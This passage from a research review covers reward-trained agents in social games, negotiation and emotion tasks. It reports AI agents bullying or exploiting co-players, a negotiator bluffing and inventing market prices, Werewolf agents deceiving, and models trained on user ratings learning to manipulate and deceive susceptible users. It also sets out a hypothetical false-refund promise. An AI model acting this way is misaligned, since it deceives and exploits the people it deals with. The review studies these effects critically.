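| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply. It then held it at a steady level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it until the shaper was taking almost all the reward. This strategy does better than any extortion strategy of Press and Dyson's kind. But the co-player could have guaranteed itself at least 1 a round by always defecting, so its payoff of 0.10 also shows how poorly it had learned.

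The shaper succeeded whether or not its co-player was cooperative from the start. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the letters that stood for the actions to obtain co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against them, though it had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative ones before it could exploit them fully. Results were similarly stable in matching pennies (0.96 to 0.99) and Chicken (2.95 to 3.00).

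The method was somewhat sensitive to how the instructions presented the game. When the instructions listed the actions in reverse order, both players began by choosing the first action almost every time. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to add a temporary incentive to explore in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and one run of Chicken still got stuck with both players swerving.

### Bullying in Chicken

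Of these games, Chicken most closely resembles dealing with an aggressor. In this version, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

The shaper bullied its co-player. Early in training the shaper largely stopped swerving, and the co-player learned to swerve almost every time. This worked even against a co-player that initially went straight about 75% of the time. In a broad sense the shaper pacified that co-player, but by deterring it rather than calming it.

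Deterrence requires the shaper to look ahead. Against a driver who goes straight 75% of the time, going straight earns an average of −3 a round, while swerving earns 1.25, so a shaper that goes straight from the start gives up 4.25 a round at first. Once its co-player has learned to swerve, the shaper earns 3 a round. This is 2 more than it would earn if it always swerved, because its co-player would then learn to go straight every time.

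Both drivers could have swerved, but that would have earned them only 2 each, so the shaper had no reason to settle for it. Two naive learners did not reach this outcome either. In each run, one ended up going straight and the other swerving, which the average of 2.00 in the table does not show.

In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a summary of earlier rounds in the episode. The learner won 80% of its runs against one co-player but lost every run against another with different initial tendencies, which suggests that these tendencies decided which naive learner won. A shaper consistently beat the second co-player, so its advantage came from more than the additional information.

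The same method produced cooperation in the stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest reward. Two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, while two who both hunt hares get 1 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3 for a hare. In 90% of runs, two naive learners ended up hunting hares. With a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting the stag.

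In the last game in the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then taught its co-player to cooperate and cooperated in return. Making an agent value peace therefore required a change to its reward. They also considered a plausible alternative, setting the shaper's reward to the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this changed the equilibrium to one in which the co-player exploits the shaper by defecting while the shaper cooperates.

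### Shapers against each other

Bullying works on a co-player that learns to give way. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the co-player does not learn to give way. They ran tournaments between several opponent-shaping methods, including M-FOS and a simplified successor called SHAPER.

In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver scores 0 in a crash, 1 for swerving when the other goes straight, 4 for going straight when the other swerves, and 3 when both swerve. SHAPER and M-FOS went straight, and both finished near the bottom. A naive learner came second, ahead of every shaping method except Reciprocator, whose rewards depend on its co-player's score. SHAPER and M-FOS also had the lowest scores against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two learned mainly to exploit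 because they had trained only against naive learners.

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, trains a neural network to determine how an agent updates its policy. The network is trained to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. During play, it receives only the agent's own payoffs and the actions in its matches, not the co-player's policy or learning rule.

In a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 5, DUOS learned to treat different co-players differently. After 50 matches between DUOS and a naive learner, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. This indicates that the cooperation resulted from the way DUOS changed its policy over time, not from the final policy alone. Two copies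 of DUOS, by contrast, ended up cooperating with each other in 99.8% of rounds.

The cooperation between copies of DUOS is weaker evidence for reward maximisation than it seems, because Lee and colleagues rewarded joint success directly. When DUOS trained against itself, they credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs. In Chicken, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. It did not give way to SHAPER and M-FOS, mostly crashed, and came third.

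*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) provides stronger support for Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, with each agent maximising only its own payoff. An agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple co-players, whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round were chosen at random. The agent had to infer from the play which kind it was facing, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

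Weis and colleagues studied in stages how this result arises. Agents trained against the simple co-players learned to identify each one and adapt to it within an episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and a new agent trained against one of them learned to extort it. When two of these extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both gradually did.

The variety of co-players was essential. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that trained with the full mixture but were told who they were playing. The second result is surprising because the extra information left both players worse off. Weis and colleagues explain that mutual influence depends on agents adapting during play, which agents do not need to learn if they know their co-player's identity. The designers had to supply a suitable population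 of co-players, although the agents needed no special mechanism for shaping.

### Exploiting bad poker players

In a zero-sum game, an agent gains nothing by making peace, so it can benefit from an irrational co-player only by exploiting their mistakes. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent to do this in two small poker games, Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Unlike most strong poker programs, the agent uses a record of earlier hands against the same co-player, which it processes with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

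The agent trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider collection of its past versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players (seven in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc). Among the flawed players, the "maniac" in Leduc tries to raise 95% of the time, while the "folder" nearly always gives up. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent against these players and others it had not faced in training. The table gives its average winnings per hand in big blinds, a standard unit of betting.

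| Co-players | Equilibrium policy | Agent without past hands | Agent with past hands | Most that anyone could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, unfamiliar | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, unfamiliar | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Hiding the past hands from the trained agent removed at least half of its winnings, so it was adapting to individual co-players. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits unfamiliar players just as well as familiar ones. That is true of its raw winnings in Leduc, but the unfamiliar players there were easier to exploit. The agent took about 72% of the possible winnings from familiar players and 60% from unfamiliar ones. In Kuhn poker, it took over 90% from familiar players and about half from unfamiliar ones.

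According to the paper's abstract, the agent loses no performance against equilibrium players, but the detailed results are a little less favourable. In Leduc, the agent lost slightly to an equilibrium policy, and a version trained only against past versions of itself also lost. The agent also lacks the guarantees that safe exploitation methods provide, and nearly all the flawed players in the tests followed fixed policies that could not set a trap for it.

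The maniac is both aggressive and irrational, so it resembles Silver and colleagues' angry aggressor more than most co-players in these experiments do. An equilibrium policy wins 0.37 per hand from it, while a perfect response would win 2.37. An agent that can exploit the aggression benefits from it, so calming the maniac down would reduce the agent's winnings.

### Inferring what others want

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, studied self-interested agents that have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Their method, HOP, uses Bayes' rule to infer each co-player's goal from its actions. If a co-player in a stag hunt keeps moving towards a hare, HOP assigns a lower probability to the stag being its goal. HOP carries what it learns into later episodes and chooses its own actions by searching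 through simulated futures in which co-players pursue their likely goals.

In one game, four agents move around a grid containing six snowdrifts. When a drift is cleared, every agent receives a reward of 6, and those who cleared it split a loss of 4. This is a larger version of Chicken, since each agent would prefer the others to do the work. When all four agents used HOP, their average reward came close to the maximum of 30.

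Huang and colleagues also placed one HOP agent with three defectors that never cleared snow. HOP scored 0.55 and the next best method scored 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the worst score among the methods tested and 1 is the score of an agent trained at length against the same co-players.

In this situation, an agent does well by giving in to the defectors. If it clears all six drifts alone, it earns 6 × (6 − 4) = 12, the same as the specially trained agent earned, while the defectors get 36 each for doing nothing. This couldn't encourage the defectors to free-ride more, because they followed a fixed rule. If the co-players could learn, the same policy could encourage them to free-ride more at the agent's expense.

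Modelling other agents in detail did not always help. In a stag hunt with one stag and four hares, HOP scored 0.51 against three co-players that always chased hares. A standard reinforcement learning agent scored 1.00 because it had already learned to hunt hares. HOP had learned during self-play to expect co-players to hunt the stag and had to unlearn this.

Huang and colleagues also describe a case of avoidance, which they call an "alliance of the disadvantaged". When agents hunted a stag together, one agent got three times the share of any partner. The other two would each get 2.5 by hunting with it in a pair, 2 if all three hunted together, and 5 if the two of them hunted without it. In the episode shown, these two, who could not communicate, moved back and forth until the third agent misjudged where they were going, then slipped away to a stag. This is one episode, not a measured rate,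 but it shows agents learning to avoid an unfair partner when nobody had rewarded avoidance.

Besides reward, HOP relied on a hand-defined set of possible goals, a built-in method for inferring co-players' goals, and a simulator for planning. Agents tested without the goal-based model adapted less well to unfamiliar co-players.

### Unfamiliar co-players

An agent that has learned to deal with its training partners may fail with others. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests for this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios and suggested that solving them requires an understanding of trust, generosity, forgiveness, stubbornness and deception.

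*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a procedure in which developers first train a population of agents in a game, so the agents know its physical rules. To test the agents, the developers then put some of them into new social situations in the same game, with both familiar and unfamiliar individuals. This separates social ability from skill at moving around or collecting things, a distinction that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also wanted.

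Several of the games involve conflict. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Melting Pot versions of Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. It also uses Clean Up, in which seven players collect apples from an orchard that stays productive only if some of them maintain it. As in Gathering, a player can fire a beam at another, which removes the target for 50 steps. An agent might use the beam to punish idlers or to get rid of competition, and the two motives can't be distinguished from its score alone.

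Most of the unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. This makes it easy to create many of them, and they can improve as learning methods do. But passing such a test shows that an agent can deal with other reward maximisers, which is only weak evidence that it can deal with people who act against their own interests. Murgoci and colleagues' unfamiliar poker players are irrational, but they are mostly new mixtures of the styles the agent trained on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their co-players adequately models human behaviour.

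The agents in these games also cannot talk to each other. Even the language models in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments could only choose between two letters, so they could not apologise, explain, threaten or negotiate. The researchers expect that allowing conversation could change the results substantially. In these games, an agent can influence a co-player only through the payoffs its actions produce, which favours deterrence and bribery over reassurance.

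None of these experiments includes an aggressor whose anger the agent could soothe, although the two-mood model would be easy to program. The nearest equivalent is one of Murgoci and colleagues' test players in Kuhn poker, which switches between the maniac's style and the folder's every 50 hands, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore adapt to the switches but cannot cause them.

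## Experiments with language models trained by reward

Unlike the agents in the game experiments, language models can apologise, explain, threaten and haggle. Several research groups have used rewards to train them to do this better. Some groups use an outcome reward, which a program computes from the result of the interaction, such as the price agreed. Others use a judge reward, based on a rating of the agent's behaviour. Outcome rewards are the fairer test of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, because any social skill the agent learns is a by-product of pursuing another goal.

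### Six tasks with an outcome reward

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research ran a broad experiment with outcome rewards in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They used a method they call SocialRL to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to represent a user against a co-player with conflicting goals. They argue that the qualities that make a model a pleasant assistant can make it a poor negotiator, since it tends to reveal private information and give way as soon as it meets resistance.

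In two of the six tasks, the agents divide items. The items in Deal-or-No-Deal are books, hats and balls, which each agent values differently, and in CaSiNo two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the agents negotiate a price. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter negotiate salary and four other terms, and in Calendar the agent arranges a meeting at a time that suits its user. The agent receives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode.

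In Craigslist, the buyer's reward depends on how far it moves the price from the listing price towards its own target:

reward = (listing price − agreed price) / (listing price − target price)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If the listing price is $275 and the target is $209, the gap is $66. A deal at $230 gives the buyer a reward of 45/66, or 0.68, and the seller 0.32. In a negotiation with these prices, the untrained model opened at $209 and eventually paid $275, for a reward of 0. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190. That price is below the target, so the model earned the full reward of 1.

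Hua and colleagues first trained a separate copy of the model for each task. The table compares these copies with the untrained model and with two much larger models from OpenAI.

| Task | Untrained | Trained | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
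| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

On average, the small trained models did about as well as GPT-5.2 and clearly worse than GPT-5.5. About two thirds of the improvement came from the two price negotiations.

### Courteous wording and firm limits

The trained models mainly became more selective about what they gave away. In CaSiNo, the untrained model asked for all three food packages and dropped its request to one after a single refusal, while the trained model would say it needed at least two. Explicit rejections rose from at most 3% of actions to about 14% in Deal-or-No-Deal and 20% in Job Interview, and the models usually added a counteroffer or an explanation. In Calendar, a model without training for that task arranged a meeting in 92% of games, but its user got nothing in 63% of games.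 After training, it arranged a meeting in 74% of games, and its user got nothing in 35%.

Hua and colleagues call the learned manner "polite commitment". They counted messages with courteous wording and those with firm wording, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable".

| Task | Courteous, untrained | Courteous, trained | Firm, untrained | Firm, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 16% | 59% | 1% | 11% |
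| Deal-or-No-Deal | 8% | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Craigslist | 53% | 51% | 3% | 23% |
| Job Interview | 35% | 40% | 2% | 43% |

The two largest increases in firm wording, in Craigslist and Job Interview, occurred in models that had also been trained to imitate sample negotiations (supervised training). The samples alone do not explain the increase, because firm wording in Craigslist was still at 3% after supervised training and reached 23% only after training by reward. With reward alone, firm wording became more common in CaSiNo but stayed rare in Deal-or-No-Deal.

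The reward formula does not reward courtesy, so the rise in courtesy in CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal suggests that courteous messages helped the agent get good deals. However, courtesy may have risen alongside some other change that led to the good deals.

The Craigslist model often justified its offers by citing market prices, but it had no information about them, so it made some up. It learned this mainly from the supervised examples, which raised the share of messages that cited market prices from 3.7% to 29.6%.

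### What the designers supplied

Both price negotiations needed supervised examples before training by reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the agent already sometimes tries, and the untrained model opened below its target in only 3% of Craigslist games. When Hua and colleagues trained it on Craigslist by reward alone, it did not improve. After training on the examples, it opened below the target in 71% of games, and further training by reward raised this to 78%.

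Training by reward also made the model concede more slowly. For the item listed at $275, the average opening offers correspond to about $212 for the untrained model, $129 after training on the examples and $111 after training by reward. By the fourth offer, the untrained model would be at $239 and the fully trained model at $210.

In the other four tasks, reward alone raised the average from 0.460 to 0.573. This gain is smaller than the gain in the overall average, but it is better evidence for the hypothesis. However, the model had learned from a great deal of human writing before it was rewarded for making deals. It could already imitate how people apologise, refuse and compromise, so the reward only had to select among these behaviours.

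The designers also built a standard of fairness into the reward for three tasks. Let *z* be the value that the agent obtains, as a share of the most it could possibly get, and let *m* be its value in a reference agreement. The reward is

*r* = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)]

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, *m* is the most the agent can get from a division that is efficient and leaves neither side preferring the other's share. In Job Interview, the reference is the agreement that is best for whichever side does worse. An agent that obtains 0.6 of the maximum receives a reward of 0.64 if the reference is 0.5, but only 0.35 if the reference is 0.8.

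A better deal always earns more, so the formula does not make the agent prefer fairness, but the gains are smaller near the maximum. With a reference of 0.5, going from 0.5 to 0.6 of the maximum adds 0.14 to the reward, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05. The agent therefore has less reason to risk a breakdown in talks to take everything. This may explain some of the moderation in these tasks.

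Hua and colleagues also tested whether reasoning explicitly about the co-player helps. Across the four tasks in this test, instructing the untrained model to infer the co-player's preferences and predict its next action lowered the average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training on examples of such reasoning, written by GPT-5.2, raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on ordinary examples. Models that predicted the next action better tended to score higher, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. Predicting actions may matter even more with an irrational co-player, whose next action can be hard to infer from what it wants.

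### Which skills carried over

Skills carried over mostly between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But the Marketplace model gained almost nothing on average across the other five tasks. Training on Calendar lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311.

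Hua and colleagues then trained one model on all six tasks in turn. It averaged 0.627 when they chose the order to make use of these effects, but 0.562 when they deliberately chose a bad one. In the good order, the model trained on Calendar first, and its Calendar score rose further, from 0.621 to 0.758, while it practised dividing things. The model may therefore have learned some general skill, but much of what it learned seems specific to a type of negotiation. None of the six tasks tests whether what it learned would help it deal with someone who is angry.

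### Judge rewards

Many social situations have no price or score from which to compute an outcome reward. For these, researchers often use Sotopia, a collection of simulated scenes in which characters have private goals. For example, one neighbour may want room for tomato plants while the other wants to keep the squash that is spreading over them.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each finished conversation for how well the agent had achieved its goal, and then to rate how much each message had contributed. A message with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation with a score of 8 would receive 4. GPT-4o did the same for the relationship between the characters and for the knowledge the agent gained, and the message's reward was the average of the three after rescaling. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rewards from the conversation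 so far, and used its predictions to train a 7-billion-parameter agent that had first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

In the 14 hardest scenes, the agent's goal score rose from 6.76 to 7.81 out of 10. Rewarding only the relationship gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding only the goal (7.21). Getting on well with the other character therefore also helped the agent reach its goal, at least in the judge's view. GPT-4o scored the full method 0.60 points higher than the version that rewarded only the goal, while human raters scored it only 0.09 higher. Yu and colleagues found that the improvement persisted across five different judge models and five different partners, but the human ratings suggest that part of it reflects preferences the models share.

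*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model through self-play, with the model playing every character in a conversation. GPT-5 then scored each character on seven criteria, including goal achievement, relationship and respect for social rules, and the combined score was the reward. The trained model also scored higher on five finer measures outside the reward, such as showing empathy and seeking compromise. Jiang and colleagues describe these behaviours as emergent, but they attribute the compromises to the judge giving a higher score for partly achieving a goal. GPT-5 also scored the finer measures.

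The second experiment used a reward for winning. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team, and everyone votes each round on whom to eliminate. Members of the winning team received 1 and the others 0, with a quarter taken off for players who had been out early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. Werewolves dealt with suspicious and hostile voters by hiding who they were and turning the vote against innocent players. Of the werewolves that survived, 59% hid their identity effectively, compared with 35% of those that did not survive. This comparison shows that deception was associated with survival, but not how much of the deception came from training.

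Jiang and colleagues began with supervised training on games by human experts, and used GPT-5 to withhold credit from messages that were unnatural, poorly reasoned or badly formatted. Without such measures, training easily failed, because a team can earn the reward for winning even if its members write nonsense.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Fudan University and the company Hello Group, presents a separate method that is also called SocialRL. A judge model scores every message on six dimensions, such as progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the other person. The weights of these dimensions change during the conversation. Coherence and rapport count more in early messages, advancing the goal counts more in the middle, and reaching a conclusion while preserving the relationship counts more near the end. The last message also receives a reward for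 the final result.

The method raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks. In one scene, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. Playing Ethan, the untrained model agreed politely with everything, left Benjamin to suggest a time limit, and scored 0 for the goal. The trained model proposed a timer and accepted Benjamin's suggestion of ninety seconds, and Benjamin later asked Ethan to hold him to it. The trained model received the full goal score without losing goodwill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models can compromise too much and respond rigidly to unexpected moves. Both weaknesses could harm the models when they deal with an aggressor.

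### Whether the judge names the ability

Calming an angry co-player usually improves the relationship, so a judge that scores relationships directly rewards pacifying. The changing weights in Wang and colleagues' method also reward a particular strategy, building rapport before pressing a demand.

A judge can recognise that a conversation went well without being able to conduct it equally well. In the hardest scenes, with GPT-4o as the partner, Yu and colleagues' small model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. The small model had evidently learned more than how to imitate GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was also the judge.

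The judge also supplies human social knowledge, and Silver and Sutton's objection to judge rewards applies to any way of calming people that the judge undervalues. Results from judge rewards can thus show that reinforcement learning improves social skills that someone already knows how to recognise, but they provide little evidence about abilities that nobody can specify.

### Insulting and pleading sellers

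Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come close to a direct test with a hostile co-player. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from another copy of the same model. The buyer's reward for a deal is

reward = (budget − agreed price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $26, a deal at $30 earns 26/30, or 0.87. Failing to reach a deal earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the episode with a reward of −1.

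The buyer learned to open with low offers without supervised examples. Hua and colleagues' model may have needed such examples because it was smaller or because of other details of the set-up. At first, the buyer's offers fell so low that talks often broke down. It then opened a little higher, and later lowered its opening offers again while still reaching a deal about 90% of the time. It also bluffed. In one negotiation with a budget of $56, it offered $30, told the seller it could go no higher, and got the item for that price.

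Liu and colleagues then changed the seller's instructions. The insulting seller used threats and harsh language, the begging seller pleaded desperately for a higher price, and the unyielding one refused nearly every offer. The buyer had trained only with an ordinary seller. The table gives average rewards.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
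| Untrained model | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

The seller's insults lowered both buyers' rewards by nearly the same amount, 0.27 for the trained model and 0.28 for GPT-5.4. The trained model still earned about four times as much as GPT-5.4 from the insulting seller, because it was better at bargaining in general and so started from a higher reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained buyer is robust to hostility, but the results do not show that it had any special skill with hostile people.

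The experiment measured only prices and deals, so it also does not show whether the seller became any calmer. The seller was instructed to be aggressive, and its mood mattered to the buyer only if it affected the price. A buyer with this reward has no reason of its own to respond to insults or distress, and the trained buyer took almost as much from the begging seller as from the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues call other models' concessions to the begging seller "artificial empathy" and regard them as a weakness. The trained buyer's response to emotional co-players is best described as standing firm, and with the begging seller it may amount to exploitation.

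The value a designer gives to a failed negotiation can push the agent in the opposite direction. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the trained agent is the seller. The seller's penalty for failing to reach a deal is worse than its reward for the worst possible contract, so a seller that is certain its buyer will never compromise does best to give in completely. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer earns 0 whether it walks away or pays its whole budget.

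### Rewarding an agent for calming someone

Another approach is to reward an agent for its effect on the other person's feelings. In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user and keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for anger or another negative emotion and one for the relationship with the agent. Each scenario sets a starting value, a success value and a failure value for each score. The agent's reward is its average progress on the two scores, where success counts as 1 and failure as −1.

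Suppose anger starts at 80, with success at 40 and failure at 100. The relationship starts at 20, with success at 50 and failure at 0. If the conversation ends with anger at 60 and the relationship at 15, the agent has gone halfway to success on the first scale (0.5) and a quarter of the way to failure on the second (−0.25). Its reward is the average, 0.125, or 12.5 on the scale Zhu and colleagues use for their results.

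The scenarios closest to Silver and colleagues' angry aggressor are called Defense. In these, the user pressures the agent, which must refuse while calming the user down. All 15 models compared, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero, meaning that on average they left the user in a worse state than at the start. Some refused rigidly, with little comfort or practical help, and others gave long, polite replies that did not address the user's concern. The same models mostly did well at comforting users who were upset about something else.

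Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 2,000 scenarios. In the full method, each reply also received credit for how much it improved the user's state compared with the average reply in the same conversation.

| Training | Defense | Average of all four types |
|---|---|---|
| None | −21.4 | −22.4 |
| Reward for the final state only | −16.0 | −4.9 |
| Final reward plus credit for each reply | +0.2 | +22.4 |

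Although this reward was given directly for the ability, it achieved little in the Defense scenarios when it came only at the end. More detailed credit raised the score to about zero, meaning the user ended in roughly the same state as at the start. This is better than making the user angrier, but far from pacifying them. An agent rewarded only for some other task would have even less information about which of its replies had helped.

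The formula also has no separate term for whether the agent maintained its refusal, so an agent that calmed the simulated user by giving in could in principle score as well as one that refused tactfully. The simulated user is also a language model with its own biases. When a different model played the user, the trained model's average fell from 22.4 to 16.6, but this was still far above the untrained model's −23.7.

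### The missing experiment

Other studies include some of what a direct test needs. *EmoDistill* (2026) studies emotion as a tactic in negotiations, such as those between a creditor and a debtor. Its main experiments keep the co-player's emotion neutral to isolate the effect of the agent's own emotional style, so the agent has no anger to calm. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates customers who have filed a formal complaint, each with a profile, a communication style and an expectation. In *DeEscalWild* (2026), one model plays a police officer and another a civilian, and two judge models rate whether the encounter moves towards a resolution. The officer has instructions to use standard de-escalation techniques, so the study does not test whether reward for another goal would lead to them.

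There is some reason to think that a reward for reaching good deals could teach a language model to calm an angry co-player. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), an analysis of disputes between buyers and sellers, found that when sellers respond angrily, both sides become angrier and the dispute ends in an impasse. An agent with this reward would then benefit from keeping the other side calm. Suppose a deal gives the agent half of what is at stake, and the chance of a deal is 40% with an angry co-player and 80% with a calm one. Calming the co-player with kind words alone would raise the agent's average share from 20% to 40% of what is at stake. If only concessions work, the agent still gains as long as it keeps more than a quarter of the total in a deal, so the same reward could teach it to appease.

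No study appears to isolate whether an agent learns to pacify others as a by-product of pursuing another goal. An experiment could give the agent an outcome reward, such as Liu and colleagues' price formula, and a co-player whose anger responds to what the agent writes, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. Anger would make a deal less likely, but the agent's reward would not include it. The researchers would measure anger separately to see whether training lowered it, and would check whether the agent did so through words, concessions or threats. A control in which anger did not affect the deal would show whether any soothing was just a habit from earlier training.

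### Rewards from users' ratings

A company could use its customers' ratings as the reward instead of designing one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to maximise the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This is social skill in the sense of "Reward is enough", since the models recognised different kinds of co-player and adapted to each, but they used it against the users.

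In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for moving a simulated listener towards a given position. The model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the gain carried over to other simulated listeners. The listeners changed their minds in fairly reasonable ways, so the experiment does not show what the model would learn to do with irrational ones.

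An agent can earn a good rating from an angry user without solving the problem. Suppose a customer has not received a refund. The agent can promise the money by Friday, although it has no power to send it, or it can admit that it has no such power and explain how to appeal. If 90% of customers give a good rating after the promise and 50% after the honest answer, training will favour the promise. The customer leaves calm but returns the following week, angrier than before. If the reward covers only one conversation, the agent gives no weight to the customer's return, as if its discount factor were 0 for everything after the conversation.

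The agent may even benefit when the customer returns, because a second rating is another chance to earn reward and the next promise may work as well as the first. A reward for improving someone's mood, such as Zhu and colleagues', has a similar weakness if an agent meets the same person repeatedly. The agent earns more from a user who arrives angry every week and leaves calm than from one who is always calm. Zhu and colleagues' agents could not take advantage of this, because each scenario is a single conversation with a fixed starting state.

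A later reward could include whether the refund came and whether the customer complained again. This would be closer to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend, but it makes learning slower and gives the agent less information about which reply helped. Adding a judge to catch manipulation is quicker. Williams and colleagues tried this and further safety training, and found that such measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

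## Experiments with human participants

The claim that agents learn to deal with irrational behaviour by maximising reward needs testing on real people, because their mistakes matter most in practice and simulated people may react differently. A simulated customer, for example, may calm down after an apology that would enrage a real one. Researchers have used reward to train agents to steer people's choices, cook with them and compete with them for territory.

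### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents to exploit the way people learn. Reinforcement learning takes far more trials than volunteers would complete, so they trained these adversaries on a model of human behaviour. They first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained an adversary against this network, rewarding it when the network behaved as they wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

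In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the task, but it was rewarded only when people chose one particular square, the target. The network had learned from 484 people. The 157 people in the test chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares offered the same number of rewards.

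The adversary did this by placing the target's rewards where people were likely to find them and using up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. In one simulation, the imitated person tended to go back to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square. The adversary placed a reward on the other square right after that try, so the person missed it.

The trick worked well only on the kind of learner that the adversary had practised with. After practising on the network that imitated people, the adversary got that network to choose the target 76% of the time, but a standard learning algorithm only 55%. An adversary that had practised on the algorithm got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time and the imitation network 58%. The adversary learned its tactics from reward alone, but for them to work on humans, the researchers had to supply records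 of human behaviour.

The second task produced a smaller effect. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people had tended to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

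### Trust for profit or for fairness

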